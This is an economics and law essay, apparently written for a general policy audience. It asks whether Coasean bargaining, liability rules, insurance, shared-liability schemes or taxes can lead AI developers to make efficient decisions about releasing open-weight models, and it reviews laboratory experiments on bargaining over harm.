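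Coase replied that the parties would tire of this or would sign contracts with penalties for desertion. According to a later calculation, bargaining succeeds five times in six if all possible payoffs are equally likely. Jean Magnan de Bornier gave the strongest reply, which was that the example works only because A and B gain by combining. If they did not, C would make a separate deal with each. Two AI developers that could pool their computing power and staff might well gain by combining, so the example could still apply to them.

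The remaining defect is that payment attracts newcomers. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, traces this objection to a 1960s argument about whether paying polluters to stop has the same effect as charging them for polluting. Several economists had concluded that the two differ only in who ends up richer. David Bramhall and Edwin Mills pointed out in 1966 that profits in the polluting industry are higher under payments than under charges, so in the long run firms will enter the industry under payments and leave it under charges. Calabresi had raised the point more tentatively the year before, writing that "in the long run people will enter those activities where they make more money". He withdrew it in 1968, arguing that the parties could bargain over the long-run effects as well. Medema remarks that this amounts to using the Coase theorem to prove itself.

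The argument about entry is stronger for open weights than for smoke. Suppose the public pays the developer in case A $80m to withhold its model, and another firm could train a similar one for $50m. Releasing the second model would do the same $100m of harm that the public has just paid to prevent. Since the first $80m is already spent, another $80m seems worth paying to avoid that harm, and the newcomer makes a $30m profit. A third firm can then do the same. After two payments, the public has spent $160m to avoid $100m of harm, and $50m of computing has gone into a model that nobody will use. If the public expects this, it won't make the first payment, and the original developer will release its model even though withholding it would have been efficient.

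Defenders of the theorem reply that if bargaining cost nothing, the public could pay every possible entrant in advance, leaving no one outside the agreement. For AI models, the possible entrants include firms that do not exist yet. Alternatively, a government could bar newcomers from releasing comparable models without permission. But a government that could enforce such a ban could also enforce it against the original developer, so it would be paying for restraint it had the power to require.

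## Liability theory when a court sets the price

If a court can set accurate damages (Rule 2), nobody has to find 10 million people, collect $6 from each or buy the last signature. The developer withholds the model in case A and releases it in case B, as it did with only one affected party.

The court also needs less information than the parties to a bargain would. The developer compares the value of the release with the damages it expects, so it can keep that value private. The court needs to know only the harm, and it can get individual awards wrong as long as the total is about right. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that jury awards can be noisy if they aren't systematically too high or too low, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay.

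Liability also helps because it applies after the harm, when the losses may be concentrated in fewer people. An expected loss of $10 per person may be a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000 to a fraudster. Before the release, 10 million people each have $10 at stake, which is too little to bargain over. Afterwards, 1,000 victims can each sue for $100,000. If the model instead cost everybody $10, say in time lost to more convincing spam, hardly anyone would sue, because the cost of making claims would deter lawsuits just as the cost of contacting people deters bargaining. Weil likewise thinks tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract, works well for concentrated harms, while a tax may suit pollution better because it harms a great many people a little.

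### Unpaid harm and uncaptured benefits

Damages lead to the right decision in every case only if the developer expects to pay for all the harm and to receive all the benefit. Let V be the value of a release to everyone, and s the share of that value that the developer captures. Let H be the harm, and r the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. A release is efficient when V is greater than H, but the developer goes ahead when

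sV > rH

In practice r will be well below 1. Some victims never learn that a model contributed to their loss. Others can't show which model it was, or decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. If victims recover 30% of the harm, the developer in case A expects to pay $30m and releases the model for a gain of $60m, which leaves society with a net loss of $40m. Any recovery rate below 60% has the same result.

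Uncaptured benefits have the opposite effect. Case B has so far assumed that the developer receives the whole $100m. Suppose instead that the $100m is the release's total value to everyone, and that the developer captures $20m of it through reputation, recruitment and sales of related services. The release still does $40m more good than harm, but a developer that owes full damages would pay $60m to earn $20m, so it withholds the model.

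The table combines the two errors. In each cell, the first figure is what the developer gains from a release and the second is what it expects to pay.

| | **Case A** (should be withheld) | **Case B** (should be released) |
|---|---|---|
| Captures 100%, pays 100% | $60m against $100m: withheld | $100m against $60m: released |
| Captures 100%, pays 30% | $60m against $30m: **wrongly released** | $100m against $18m: released |
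| Captures 20%, pays 100% | $12m against $100m: withheld | $20m against $60m: **wrongly withheld** |
| Captures 20%, pays 30% | $12m against $30m: withheld | $20m against $18m: released |

In the bottom row, the developer captures only part of the benefits and pays for only part of the harm, but the two errors offset each other and it makes the right choice in both cases. If s and r were equal, it would always do so. This is the best economic argument for making open-weight developers pay for only part of the harm, but it depends on luck, because no court or legislature sets the two shares to match. A developer that captured 60% of the benefits, perhaps by selling computing services to people who ran the free model, would gain $36m in case A and expect to pay $30m in damages, so it would release.

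Even a perfect match would correct only the decision to release. Suppose that removing certain material from the training data would cost $10m and reduce the harm by $30m, without making the model less useful to anyone else. A developer that pays for all the harm would remove the material because doing so saves it $30m in liability, but a developer that pays for only 30% would save $9m, less than the cost of removal, and would leave the material in.

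### Harm larger than the developer

A developer can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. Suppose the $100m of harm in case A is really a 1% chance of a $10bn disaster, and the developer has $1bn. If the disaster happens, the victims recover $1bn and bear the other $9bn themselves. The developer's expected payment is therefore 1% of $1bn, or $10m, so it releases the model to gain $60m. The threat of damages would stop it only if it had more than $6bn in assets.

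A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. For the worst feared outcomes from AI, every developer may be judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives as reference points the $125bn of damage from Hurricane Katrina and the estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Once the possible damages exceed a developer's assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the developer is liable for whatever happens, it loses everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the more profitable release.

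### Passing the bill along a chain of contracts

A developer rarely does the harm itself, so the law could make the user pay instead. If contracts cost nothing to write and everyone could pay the damages they owed, it would make no difference which of them was liable, for the same reason that Coase's steer costs the rancher $3 under either rule. For example, a developer might sell access to its model to a software company, which sells a medical assistant to hospitals. If the law holds the developer liable, the developer will charge the software company more or require it to buy insurance, and the software company will pass the cost on. If the law holds the hospitals liable, they will pay less for the product or demand a guarantee from the seller. Insurers will charge careless customers more and turn some of them away.

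This stops working when the person at the end of the chain has no money. A fraudster who can't pay damages has nothing to lose from an award against him, and requiring him to carry insurance won't help, since he is already breaking the law. When the harm is too large for the user to pay for, there is a good case for holding the largest company in the chain liable, because it is the most likely to be able to pay. But this rule favours concentration, since a large company can spread the risk over more customers than a small one. For small harms that users can afford to pay for, it makes more sense to hold the users liable, because they can usually avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

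A developer that releases its weights openly can't pass the cost of liability on to users. A developer with a million paying customers and $100m of expected damages can add $100 to each customer's bill and refuse customers who look dangerous. A developer that gives its weights away has no bills to add to and often doesn't know who its users are, so it bears the whole $100m. Full liability would then confine open releases to models that pose little danger to outsiders, unless developers found safeguards that users couldn't cheaply train away.

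The usual legal rules for dividing damages among defendants don't help much either. In the AXRP interview, Weil considers a company that builds a model, another that adapts it and a third that sells the result. Most American states let a victim collect the whole judgment from any one of the liable parties, which can then sue the others for their shares. If the people who adapted an open model are anonymous or have no money, the developer can't recover their shares.

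### The companies that run the model

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users pay a hosting company to run the model for them. The host has a contract with each user, can see unusual patterns of use, and can close accounts. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders" of misuse, meaning the parties who can prevent it at the lowest cost. He mainly has in mind developers that sell access to their own closed models, and he doesn't propose a liability rule, but his reasoning also applies to a company that runs someone else's open model.

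A duty on hosts could change which decision is efficient. Suppose that 60% of the harm in case A comes from people who use hosts, and that monitoring costs the hosts $5m and prevents four-fifths of that harm. The total harm then falls from $100m to $52m. Adding the cost of monitoring brings the total to $57m, slightly less than the $60m the release is worth, so release is now efficient. Damages on the developer alone would not achieve this, because the developer cannot see the hosts' user accounts.

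The figure of 60% is the weak point, because criminals who expect monitoring can move to their own machines or to a host in another country, and the most capable have the most reason to. A platform that only stores the file for others to download, as Hugging Face does for many models, can track downloads but not how people use the model afterwards. Duties on hosts therefore work better against casual misusers than against determined attackers, which is a problem if a few determined attackers cause most of the harm.

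### Strict liability or negligence

The analysis so far has assumed strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The two leading academic positions on AI liability differ on which rule to apply, in large part because of the benefits that developers don't capture.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues for strict liability on the ground that courts apply the test of reasonable care too narrowly. When the driver of a heavy car hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether he should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. They would check whether a company followed established safety practices, but not whether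 it should have built or deployed the system at all. Strict liability would make the company weigh that larger decision, and would reward it for finding new precautions.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, denies that courts are so limited. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge who said that if people cannot play cricket on a certain ground without substantial risk, they should not play there. If he is right, a court can hold that the release itself was negligent. This matters more than any other question about care for open weights, because the developer can't prevent harm after release.

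His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay all the costs of an activity without receiving all the benefits. He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet. Almost nobody thinks the developer should pay for that theft, and a developer that had to pay would make its model worse at teaching programming for everybody. He adds that once many powerful models are in circulation, releasing another one with hacking skills might help defenders more than attackers.

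A well-informed court would get both cases right under negligence, even if the developer captured only a fifth of the benefits. In case B the court would compare $100m of benefits to everyone with $60m of harm, find the release reasonable and award nothing, so the developer would go ahead for its $20m. In case A the harm outweighs the benefits, so the developer would owe $100m and withhold the model. But the victims in case B would bear their $60m of losses, just as they would if the developer had an unconditional right to release. The court would also have to estimate V, not just H. The great advantage of damages was that only the developer needed to know V, but the developer of an open model doesn't know most of it, because it goes to users whom nobody has counted.

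In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that excusing developers from liability for part of the harm is a badly aimed way to reward useful work, and would rather deal with uncaptured benefits through subsidies. An $80m subsidy in case B would raise the developer's gain from $20m to $100m, so the developer could pay full damages and still come out ahead. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't affect how a developer's model answers a particular request. Even a heavily subsidised company would make its model refuse to write code that is useful to most people and dangerous in a few hands.

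That reply is stronger for closed models than for open ones. Users of an open model can remove its refusals, so the developer has less reason to fine-tune them for fear of liability. Its main decision is therefore whether to release the model, and a lump sum can correct that decision. The developer would still have some reason to leave useful but risky material out of the training data. Someone would also have to work out that the lump sum should be $80m.

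### Can negligence discipline a developer that cannot pay?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also works better when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, because a careful developer might escape liability altogether. His example is a company with $5bn in assets that could cause a $200bn catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10m and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50m and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200m and leaves 0.1%. Counting the expected harm, the comprehensive programme is easily the best for society.

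Under strict liability, the company compares the extra cost of each programme with the reduction in its own expected losses. Moving from basic to advanced costs another $40m but lowers the expected payment by only $25m, from $50m (1% of $5bn) to $25m (0.5%), so the company stays with the basic programme. Under negligence, the company adopts the advanced programme if the court would accept it as reasonable care, because spending the extra $40m removes the whole expected payment of $50m.

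On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence doesn't give the company enough incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, although he says it gives a significant incentive for that programme too. The comprehensive programme costs $190m more than the basic one and can save the company at most $50m. The company would therefore choose the basic programme if a court required the comprehensive one, but would adopt the advanced programme if the court required only that. The same limit applies to the developer with $1bn in case A, which gains $60m from the release and expects to lose only $10m even if a court is certain to find the release negligent.

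Ramakrishnan identifies another bad incentive, which negligence may do more to correct than strict liability: a developer can reduce its liability by choosing a more dangerous form of release. A developer that runs its own model can keep records of who used it, and a victim's lawyer may obtain them. After an open release, the victim of a cyberattack will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Suppose that opening a model raises the harm from $70m to $100m but lowers the share that victims recover from 80% to 30%. The developer's expected liability falls from $56m to $30m, so it saves $26m by opening the model. Under strict liability, nothing offsets that saving. Under negligence, a court might treat choosing the riskier release without a good reason as a failure of care, but a victim who cannot identify the model will not get to make that argument.

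### Charging for the disasters that did not happen

Weil proposes making judgment-proof developers pay earlier, in cases where the harm was small enough for them to pay for but could easily have been much worse. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

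To deter correctly, though, the court must also allow for the chance that no such warning case occurs. In case A, the developer with $1bn already expects to pay $10m for the disaster itself, which leaves $90m of expected harm to charge in other ways. If there is a 20% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, punitive damages of $450m would be enough, and the developer could pay them. If the chance is 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8bn, which is more than the developer has. With these figures, the method works only if the chance of a revealing accident is at least 9%.

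Weil accepts that his proposal fails if warning cases are unlikely. He also concedes that American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and are reluctant to let them exceed ordinary damages by a large multiple. He wants courts or legislatures to change those rules. He answers the complaint that no jury could estimate a 0.2% risk by saying that regulators have to make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong. That is a fair reply, but a regulator can stop a release. A jury that learns from the first accident that an open model is dangerous can punish its developer and deter the next release, while copies of the model stay in use.

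Open models can contribute to some harms for which no court would award damages against their developers. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. But suppose Chinese laboratories learn from Meta's model, and OpenAI feels pressure to move faster and releases a system that causes harm. No court would trace that harm back to Meta. Weil, who otherwise wants tort law at the centre of AI policy, sees this as a reason to consider regulating open releases directly.

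### Insurance bought before the release

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers would then pay premiums in advance for the risk of damages too large for them to pay themselves. A break-even insurer would charge $100m to cover a 1% chance of a $10bn disaster. The developer in case A would not pay that for a release worth $60m.

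The result now depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 0.5%, it charges $50m and the release goes ahead. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires well because they have records of millions of houses, but they have no comparable records for AI catastrophes. In the AXRP interview, Weil says existing policies tend to cap coverage at around $10bn. Under his proposal, a developer that could find neither an insurer nor enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy. The insurer would then have something close to the veto that Rule 1 gives the public, without anyone having to ask 10 million people.

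But an insurer has no reason to care about benefits that the developer doesn't capture. The developer in case B that gains only $20m would face a premium of $60m and withhold a model that it ought to release. Open weights raise a further problem. An insurer normally protects itself by raising next year's premium or cancelling the policy, but neither step removes copies of the model that are already public. One premium, paid at release, would therefore have to cover the harm for as long as anyone runs the model.

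### Making the other developers pay

Friedman proposes that when a leading AI company causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky its business is, according to a formula that might use its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have similar funds for the customers of failed insurance companies.

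In case A, the releasing developer would lose its $1bn in a disaster and its rivals would pay the remaining $9bn. This doesn't directly change the developer's own calculation, since it still expects to pay $10m and gain $60m. But the rivals now expect to lose $90m. The developer's net gain is only $50m, so they could offer it anything between $50m and $90m to withhold the model, and both sides would be better off. A harm spread over 10 million strangers would have become a dispute among a handful of companies that know each other, have lawyers and understand the technology. These are about the best conditions for a Coasean bargain that this field could offer.

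Friedman doesn't describe the scheme as Coasean, but he expects the companies to monitor each other and negotiate agreements on safety practices, audits and shared tools. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law. The earlier bargaining problems would return in a milder form. Nine rivals with $10m each at stake might still wait for one another to pay, and a company could threaten to release a model so that the others would pay it not to. Competitors allowed to agree on what to withhold might also withhold models that threatened their profits more than they threatened the public.

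The formula would have to measure riskiness, but the suggested inputs don't account for how open-weight models differ from closed ones. A free model can bring in little revenue and still do more harm than a closed model of the same size. Friedman recognises that companies may take more risks if others share the cost, and his simplest safeguard is to make the liable company use up its own money first. He also notes that the scheme has no effect unless courts find companies liable. If victims cannot show which open model did the damage, there is no excess bill to share. A developer in a country outside the scheme also wouldn't owe anything under it.

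### Compensation from a common fund

A fund can pay victims without anyone having to prove fault. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for precedents in other industries that can do great damage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up no-fault schemes for people injured by vaccines, so that victims didn't have to sue and manufacturers didn't face the threat of lawsuits. In nuclear power, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable, required them to carry private insurance up to a limit, and backed that insurance with a government guarantee.

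Tran accepts the no-fault principle but doubts that governments should back such a fund for AI. Vaccines protect the whole population, whereas private companies build AI mainly for profit, and a public guarantee could leave taxpayers covering the losses while the companies kept the gains. Weil also rejects the nuclear model, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He therefore wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

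Tran's objection is weaker for models that anyone can download for free, because much of the gain goes to the public. A fund separates what the victims receive from what the developer pays, so the developer could contribute the same share of the harm as it captures of the benefits, and the government could pay the rest. A developer that captures 20% would release in case B, where it would pay $12m and gain $20m, and withhold in case A, where it would pay $20m and gain $12m. The victims would receive full compensation in case B. This scheme deliberately recreates the offsetting errors in the earlier table. It requires an official estimate of how much of a model's value its developer captures, and it still leaves the developer with too little reason to spend money on precautions.

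### A tax on release

The government could instead charge the developer for the expected harm when it releases the model. A tax of $100m in case A and $60m in case B would lead to the right decisions without victims having to sue or prove that a particular model caused a particular loss. It would also solve most of the judgment-proof problem, because a developer with $1bn can pay $100m for a 1% chance of a $10bn disaster, even though it could not pay for the disaster itself.

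Weil thinks taxes are right for climate change but wrong for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and officials can measure the tonnes, but flood victims can't trace their losses to a particular power station. With AI, he expects that officials would struggle to measure how much risk a particular model adds, while the victims of an accident could often tell which system was responsible. Open-weight models have both problems. Their risk is as hard to measure in advance as that of any other AI model, and the harm is hard to trace afterwards once strangers are running modified copies. The case for a tax over damages is therefore stronger for open models than for AI in general, but only because damages work so badly for them.

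The estimate wouldn't have to be exact. Any tax above $60m stops the release in case A, and any tax below $100m allows the one in case B. The harm from everyday fraud can easily be estimated that closely because there are statistics on it. A rare catastrophe is much harder to estimate. One expert may put its probability at 1% and another at 0.1%, and the tax in case A would then be $100m or $10m depending on which expert the government believed.

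Uncaptured benefits also change the correct tax, which is the harm minus the benefits that go to people other than the developer. In case B, others receive $80m of benefits, so the tax is minus $20m, and the government should pay the developer that amount to release. In case A, others receive $48m of the $60m in benefits, so the tax is $52m, still far more than the developer's $12m. A government that ignored these benefits and taxed the full harm would block both releases.

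### A penalty for staying closed

Regulators sometimes lean the other way and give open models lighter legal duties than closed ones. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out how developers would respond. In their model, a developer decides how open to make a system, on a scale from 0 (not on the market) to 1 (everything public). A second company then adapts the system for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold of openness, θ, and any system on the market below it costs the developer a penalty, p. The developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening up to the threshold when

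p = θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Here α₀ is the system's performance before the second company's work and α₁ is its performance afterwards. The symbol δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed system, ε is its gain in reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of running the system. The square bracket is the developer's net loss from opening the system completely. The developer pays for preparing and documenting the release and loses its revenue from selling access, but it gains reputation and leaves the running costs to others.

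If the penalty is smaller than this, the developer keeps the system closed and pays the penalty, so regulation adds a cost without making the system more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer takes the system off the market. Between these extremes, the effect depends on how good the system is initially. If the system is weak, some combinations of threshold and penalty benefit both companies, because the second company improves it so much once it has access. If it is strong, a stricter threshold can get the developer to open it, but the second company gains at the developer's expense.

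The model covers benefits that developers don't capture but leaves out harm to outsiders, and Qiu and colleagues list safety risks among their omissions. Adding the harm shows why a penalty on closed models is a poor substitute for a subsidy to open ones. In case B, a developer that captures $20m and owes $60m in damages loses $40m by releasing. A penalty of more than $40m would make staying closed even worse, but the developer could instead offer its AI model to nobody. That costs it nothing, and the public loses a release that was worth having.

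## Laboratory experiments on bargaining over harm

Nearly all the damages, taxes and funds in the last section needed somebody to estimate the harm. A private bargain would avoid that, if people can reach one. Since the early 1980s, economists have tested whether they can by paying volunteers, mostly students, to bargain in a laboratory. Groups of up to 20 have usually reached the efficient outcome, even when they had little self-interested reason to. But the experimenters made bargaining much easier by bringing everyone together, inviting them to bargain and enforcing whatever they agreed.

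### Two people and a list of payoffs

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the best-known series of these experiments. McAdams (1998), a review of experiments on law and economics, describes their first design, published in 1982. Two students, A and B, sat in a room with a list of seven numbered outcomes. Outcome 6 paid A $11 and B nothing, outcome 0 paid B $12 and A nothing, and outcome 1 paid A $4 and B $10. A coin flip made one student the "controller", who could pick any outcome without the other's consent. Acting alone, A would pick outcome 6 and B would pick outcome 0. Outcome 1 had the largest total, $14, so the other student could pay the controller to choose it and still come out ahead. Moving control from A to B corresponds to changing the rule from "pollutee pays" to "polluter pays".

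Some groups had three members. Some students saw only their own payoffs but could tell each other what those payoffs were. "Joint controllers" were two people who each chose a number, and the lower number counted.

| Group | Payoffs visible | Efficient outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one controller | Everyone's | 23 of 24 |
| Two people, one controller | Own only | 19 of 20 |
| Three people | Everyone's | 27 of 29 |
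| Three people, one controller | Own only | 19 of 21 |
| Three people, joint controllers | Own only | 9 of 15 |

In 1985, Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee added a comparison group that could not bargain, which Hoffman and Spitzer had lacked. None of the 12 pairs without side payments chose the efficient outcome, while 15 of the 17 pairs with side payments and a single controller did.

More than half of Hoffman and Spitzer's bargains ended within a dollar of an even split. Controllers who could have taken $11 on their own settled for about $7. People that generous would be unlikely to harm a neighbour, so the result might not carry over to a company. In later experiments, controllers were much less generous, but bargaining remained efficient. When students won the controller's role in a game and were told they had earned it, nearly even splits fell to 32%, from 61% among controllers who were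 not told this. Across all versions of that experiment, 91% of pairs still reached the efficient outcome. Harrison and McKee found that raising the gain from a deal from $1 to $2 reduced generous splits from 9 in 15 to 1 in 9.

Critics also objected that people might refuse to sell their dignity or comfort for cash. Hoffman and Spitzer, with Don Coursey, therefore introduced a real harm. One student, the victim, could end up having to hold an ounce of a very bitter liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds, a far smaller harm than losing one's savings to fraud. The other student, the polluter, received $20 if the victim tasted the liquid and nothing otherwise. Other people had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, so tasting was efficient. The victim tasted it in all 22 cases where the polluter was in control and in 16 of the 18 where the victim was. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe,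 1998) reports that victims who agreed to taste started with $10 and ended up with $19.06 on average.

### Groups of ten and twenty

Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, extended the design to as many as 20 people. Of 445 decisions, 93% were efficient (94% when everybody's payoffs were visible and 91% when they weren't). Groups of 10 and 20 did best, at 98%. Medema and Zerbe report 100% for groups of 20. In the groups of 20, one student faced 19 others, who dealt with the difficulty of bargaining in large numbers by choosing representatives. The students had little money at stake.

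Harrison, Hoffman and colleagues (1987), in *Coasian Solutions to the Externality Problem in Experimental Markets*, studied the question in experimental markets instead of with a payoff list. Medema's online appendix to his review lists the study among the experiments in which people tended to split the gains evenly.

It is surprising that bargaining succeeded among 20 people. Suppose they faced the earlier problem, in which half the public would lose $20 each from a release, only the people themselves know who is exposed, and each exposed person has to pay $12 for restraint. One answer would have at most about an 18% chance of tipping the decision, so telling the truth would be worth at most about $3.50 to an exposed person. That is much more than the half a cent it was worth among 10 million people, but well short of $12. Hoffman and Spitzer's students had different payoffs, so this is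 not a direct test, but it suggests that groups of this size cooperate because of something besides self-interest, such as honesty, politeness or the embarrassment of haggling in front of 19 other people. All three would be much weaker in a developer's negotiations with millions of strangers.

Hoffman and Spitzer concluded that judges and legislators should presume that people will bargain to an efficient result, and should therefore prefer injunctions to damages (in the terms used earlier, property rules to liability rules). Medema and Zerbe think this goes too far even for disputes among 20 people. The students were much alike, whereas a neighbourhood contains light sleepers, people with emphysema, and perhaps one or two residents who would obstruct any settlement.

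### Holdout and free-riding

The worst result in the 1982 experiment, 9 efficient outcomes in 15, came from groups in which two people shared control and nobody could see the others' payoffs. Shared control alone does not seem to explain this result. Harrison and McKee also tried a joint rule, under which both people had to agree or risk a poor outcome, and 33 of 34 decisions were efficient when students could see all the payoffs. A public with a right of refusal would have both shared control and hidden payoffs, with millions of people in control instead of two.

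Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, studied holdout more directly, with a buyer who needed several sellers to agree. Sellers often held out, and doing so was profitable on average. When bargaining could last several rounds, both sides opened more aggressively, but nearly all the deals eventually went through. Both sides were less aggressive when delay was costly. These results are encouraging for a developer that needs the consent of a few large firms, since its model loses value while they negotiate, but they are little help to one that needs 10 million signatures, because it would run out of time before making everyone a first offer.

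In the earlier example of two factories and a third firm, bargaining could continue without settling because no division of the money satisfied every pair. Economists call the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving "the core", and in that example the core was empty. Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009), in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, compared laboratory games with and without a core and found that this difference had an important influence on how bargaining went. Good communication and enforceable contracts may therefore not be enough for bargaining to succeed, even among a few people.

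Experiments on free-riding usually leave out bargaining. Each person receives tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common fund that benefits the whole group. McAdams's review reports more cooperation than game theory predicts. The result that seems most favourable to large groups comes from *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994), which compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When each dollar given returned 30 cents to every member, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the smaller ones.

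With a return of 30 cents to each member, a gift of $1 in a group of 100 creates $30 of benefits. Buying restraint in case A costs $60m and avoids $100m of harm, so even if the deal succeeds, each dollar paid creates only $1.67 of benefits, shared among 10 million people. The person who paid the dollar gets back about 0.00002 cents. Isaac and colleagues also tried a return of 3 cents in groups of 40, and people gave less. Their experiments are good evidence that group size alone does not destroy cooperation, but they held the return to each contributor constant as groups grew, and in a real public it falls.

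### Screens, secrets and disputed figures

Almost everyone in the Hoffman and Spitzer series bargained face to face. Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, repeated the two-person design with visible payoffs but had some pairs type messages instead. Each student made ten decisions. The face-to-face pairs replicated the earlier result, and nearly all were efficient by the later rounds. Online chat lowered the share of efficient decisions by 22.5 percentage points, and even experienced pairs levelled off at about 80%. Controllers were more than four times as self-regarding online, often rejecting an offer that would have raised the total payoff and taking their own best outcome instead. Backstrom and colleagues suspect that face-to-face controllers wanted to do the same but avoided it to escape an awkward confrontation.

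The subjects in these experiments bargained in pairs, with no private information and nobody to free-ride on. A bargain with a dispersed public would have to happen online, so the drop is directly relevant. The evidence on larger groups is more mixed. Backstrom and colleagues cite one contribution experiment in which groups cooperated well in a chatroom, but not when they could send each other only numbers. An online petition with a box for a pledge is closer to the numbers-only version.

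Efficiency falls much further when the bargaining problem is harder. McAdams describes an experiment by the law professor Stewart Schwab, whose students negotiated a union contract for a course grade. The contract covered wages, holidays, noise and the company's right to move work to another plant, and each side knew only its own priorities. Only 20% of the 108 contracts captured all the available gains. Almost all got the wage right, but only 31% included enough holiday. A deal over a model would also have several parts, such as the release date, the capabilities to remove, the tests to run and the price. Schwab also found that the side the law favoured at the start made no significant difference to how many contracts were efficient, which supports Coase.

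Most of these students had firm figures for their own payoffs, but in experiments on lawsuits the size of the harm is itself in dispute. George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony about an accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked each to predict what a judge had awarded. The award was $30,560, and the plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 more than the defendants'. In a later version, 94% of pairs settled if they learned their roles after reading the testimony, but only 72% did if they learned them before. A developer and its critics know which side they are on before they read a safety report, so giving them the same evidence may not bring their estimates of the harm closer.

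*Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) surveys four reviews of this literature. One, a statistical analysis that pools many experiments, found that transaction costs and time limits made efficient outcomes less likely, while information and face-to-face bargaining made them more likely. Another found that people trade less when one side knows more than the other, as the developer of an unreleased model usually would.

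### Asking prices and paying prices

The experiments with payoff lists all used money, which is worth the same to a person whether she is gaining it or giving it up, so they could not have detected the gap described earlier, in which people demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) looked for this gap by giving mugs to half of a group of students and letting them trade with the other half. They assigned the 22 mugs at random, so about 11 should have changed hands, but each of four rounds produced only one to four trades. Owners typically asked about $5.25, roughly twice what the others would pay. When the same students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for fixed sums, the number of trades was close to the prediction.

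Medema and Zerbe report that experience did not close the gap, and that Kahneman and colleagues expected it to be widest for things that are hard to replace, such as clean air or a view. Safety from fraud or disease also seems hard to replace.

As case A showed earlier, such a gap defeats invariance even if bargaining costs nothing. The cases it affects can be stated generally. Let a be the total that the affected public would demand to accept a release, w the total it would pay to prevent one, and v what the release is worth to the developer. Under polluter pays, the developer releases the model if v is greater than a. Under pollutee pays, it releases if v is greater than w. The starting assignment therefore decides the outcome whenever

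w < v < a

If people demand twice as much to accept the harm as they would pay to prevent it, case A falls inside this range, because the release is worth $60m and the two prices are $50m and $100m. In case B, the prices would be $30m and $60m and the release is worth $100m, so the developer releases under both assignments. The gap matters when the release's value falls between the two prices, so a wider gap affects more cases.

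Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) doubted that mugs become more valuable to their owners. They suspected that students were following ordinary haggling habits, where a seller starts high and a buyer starts low. They explained the procedure at length, gave paid practice, kept answers anonymous and used a pricing method that made stating one's true value the best strategy. The gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets. The harm from a released model is closer to a lottery ticket than to a mug. And if the gap does come from haggling habits, people would bring those habits to a real negotiation too, because the 10 million people involved would not get the training that the students did.

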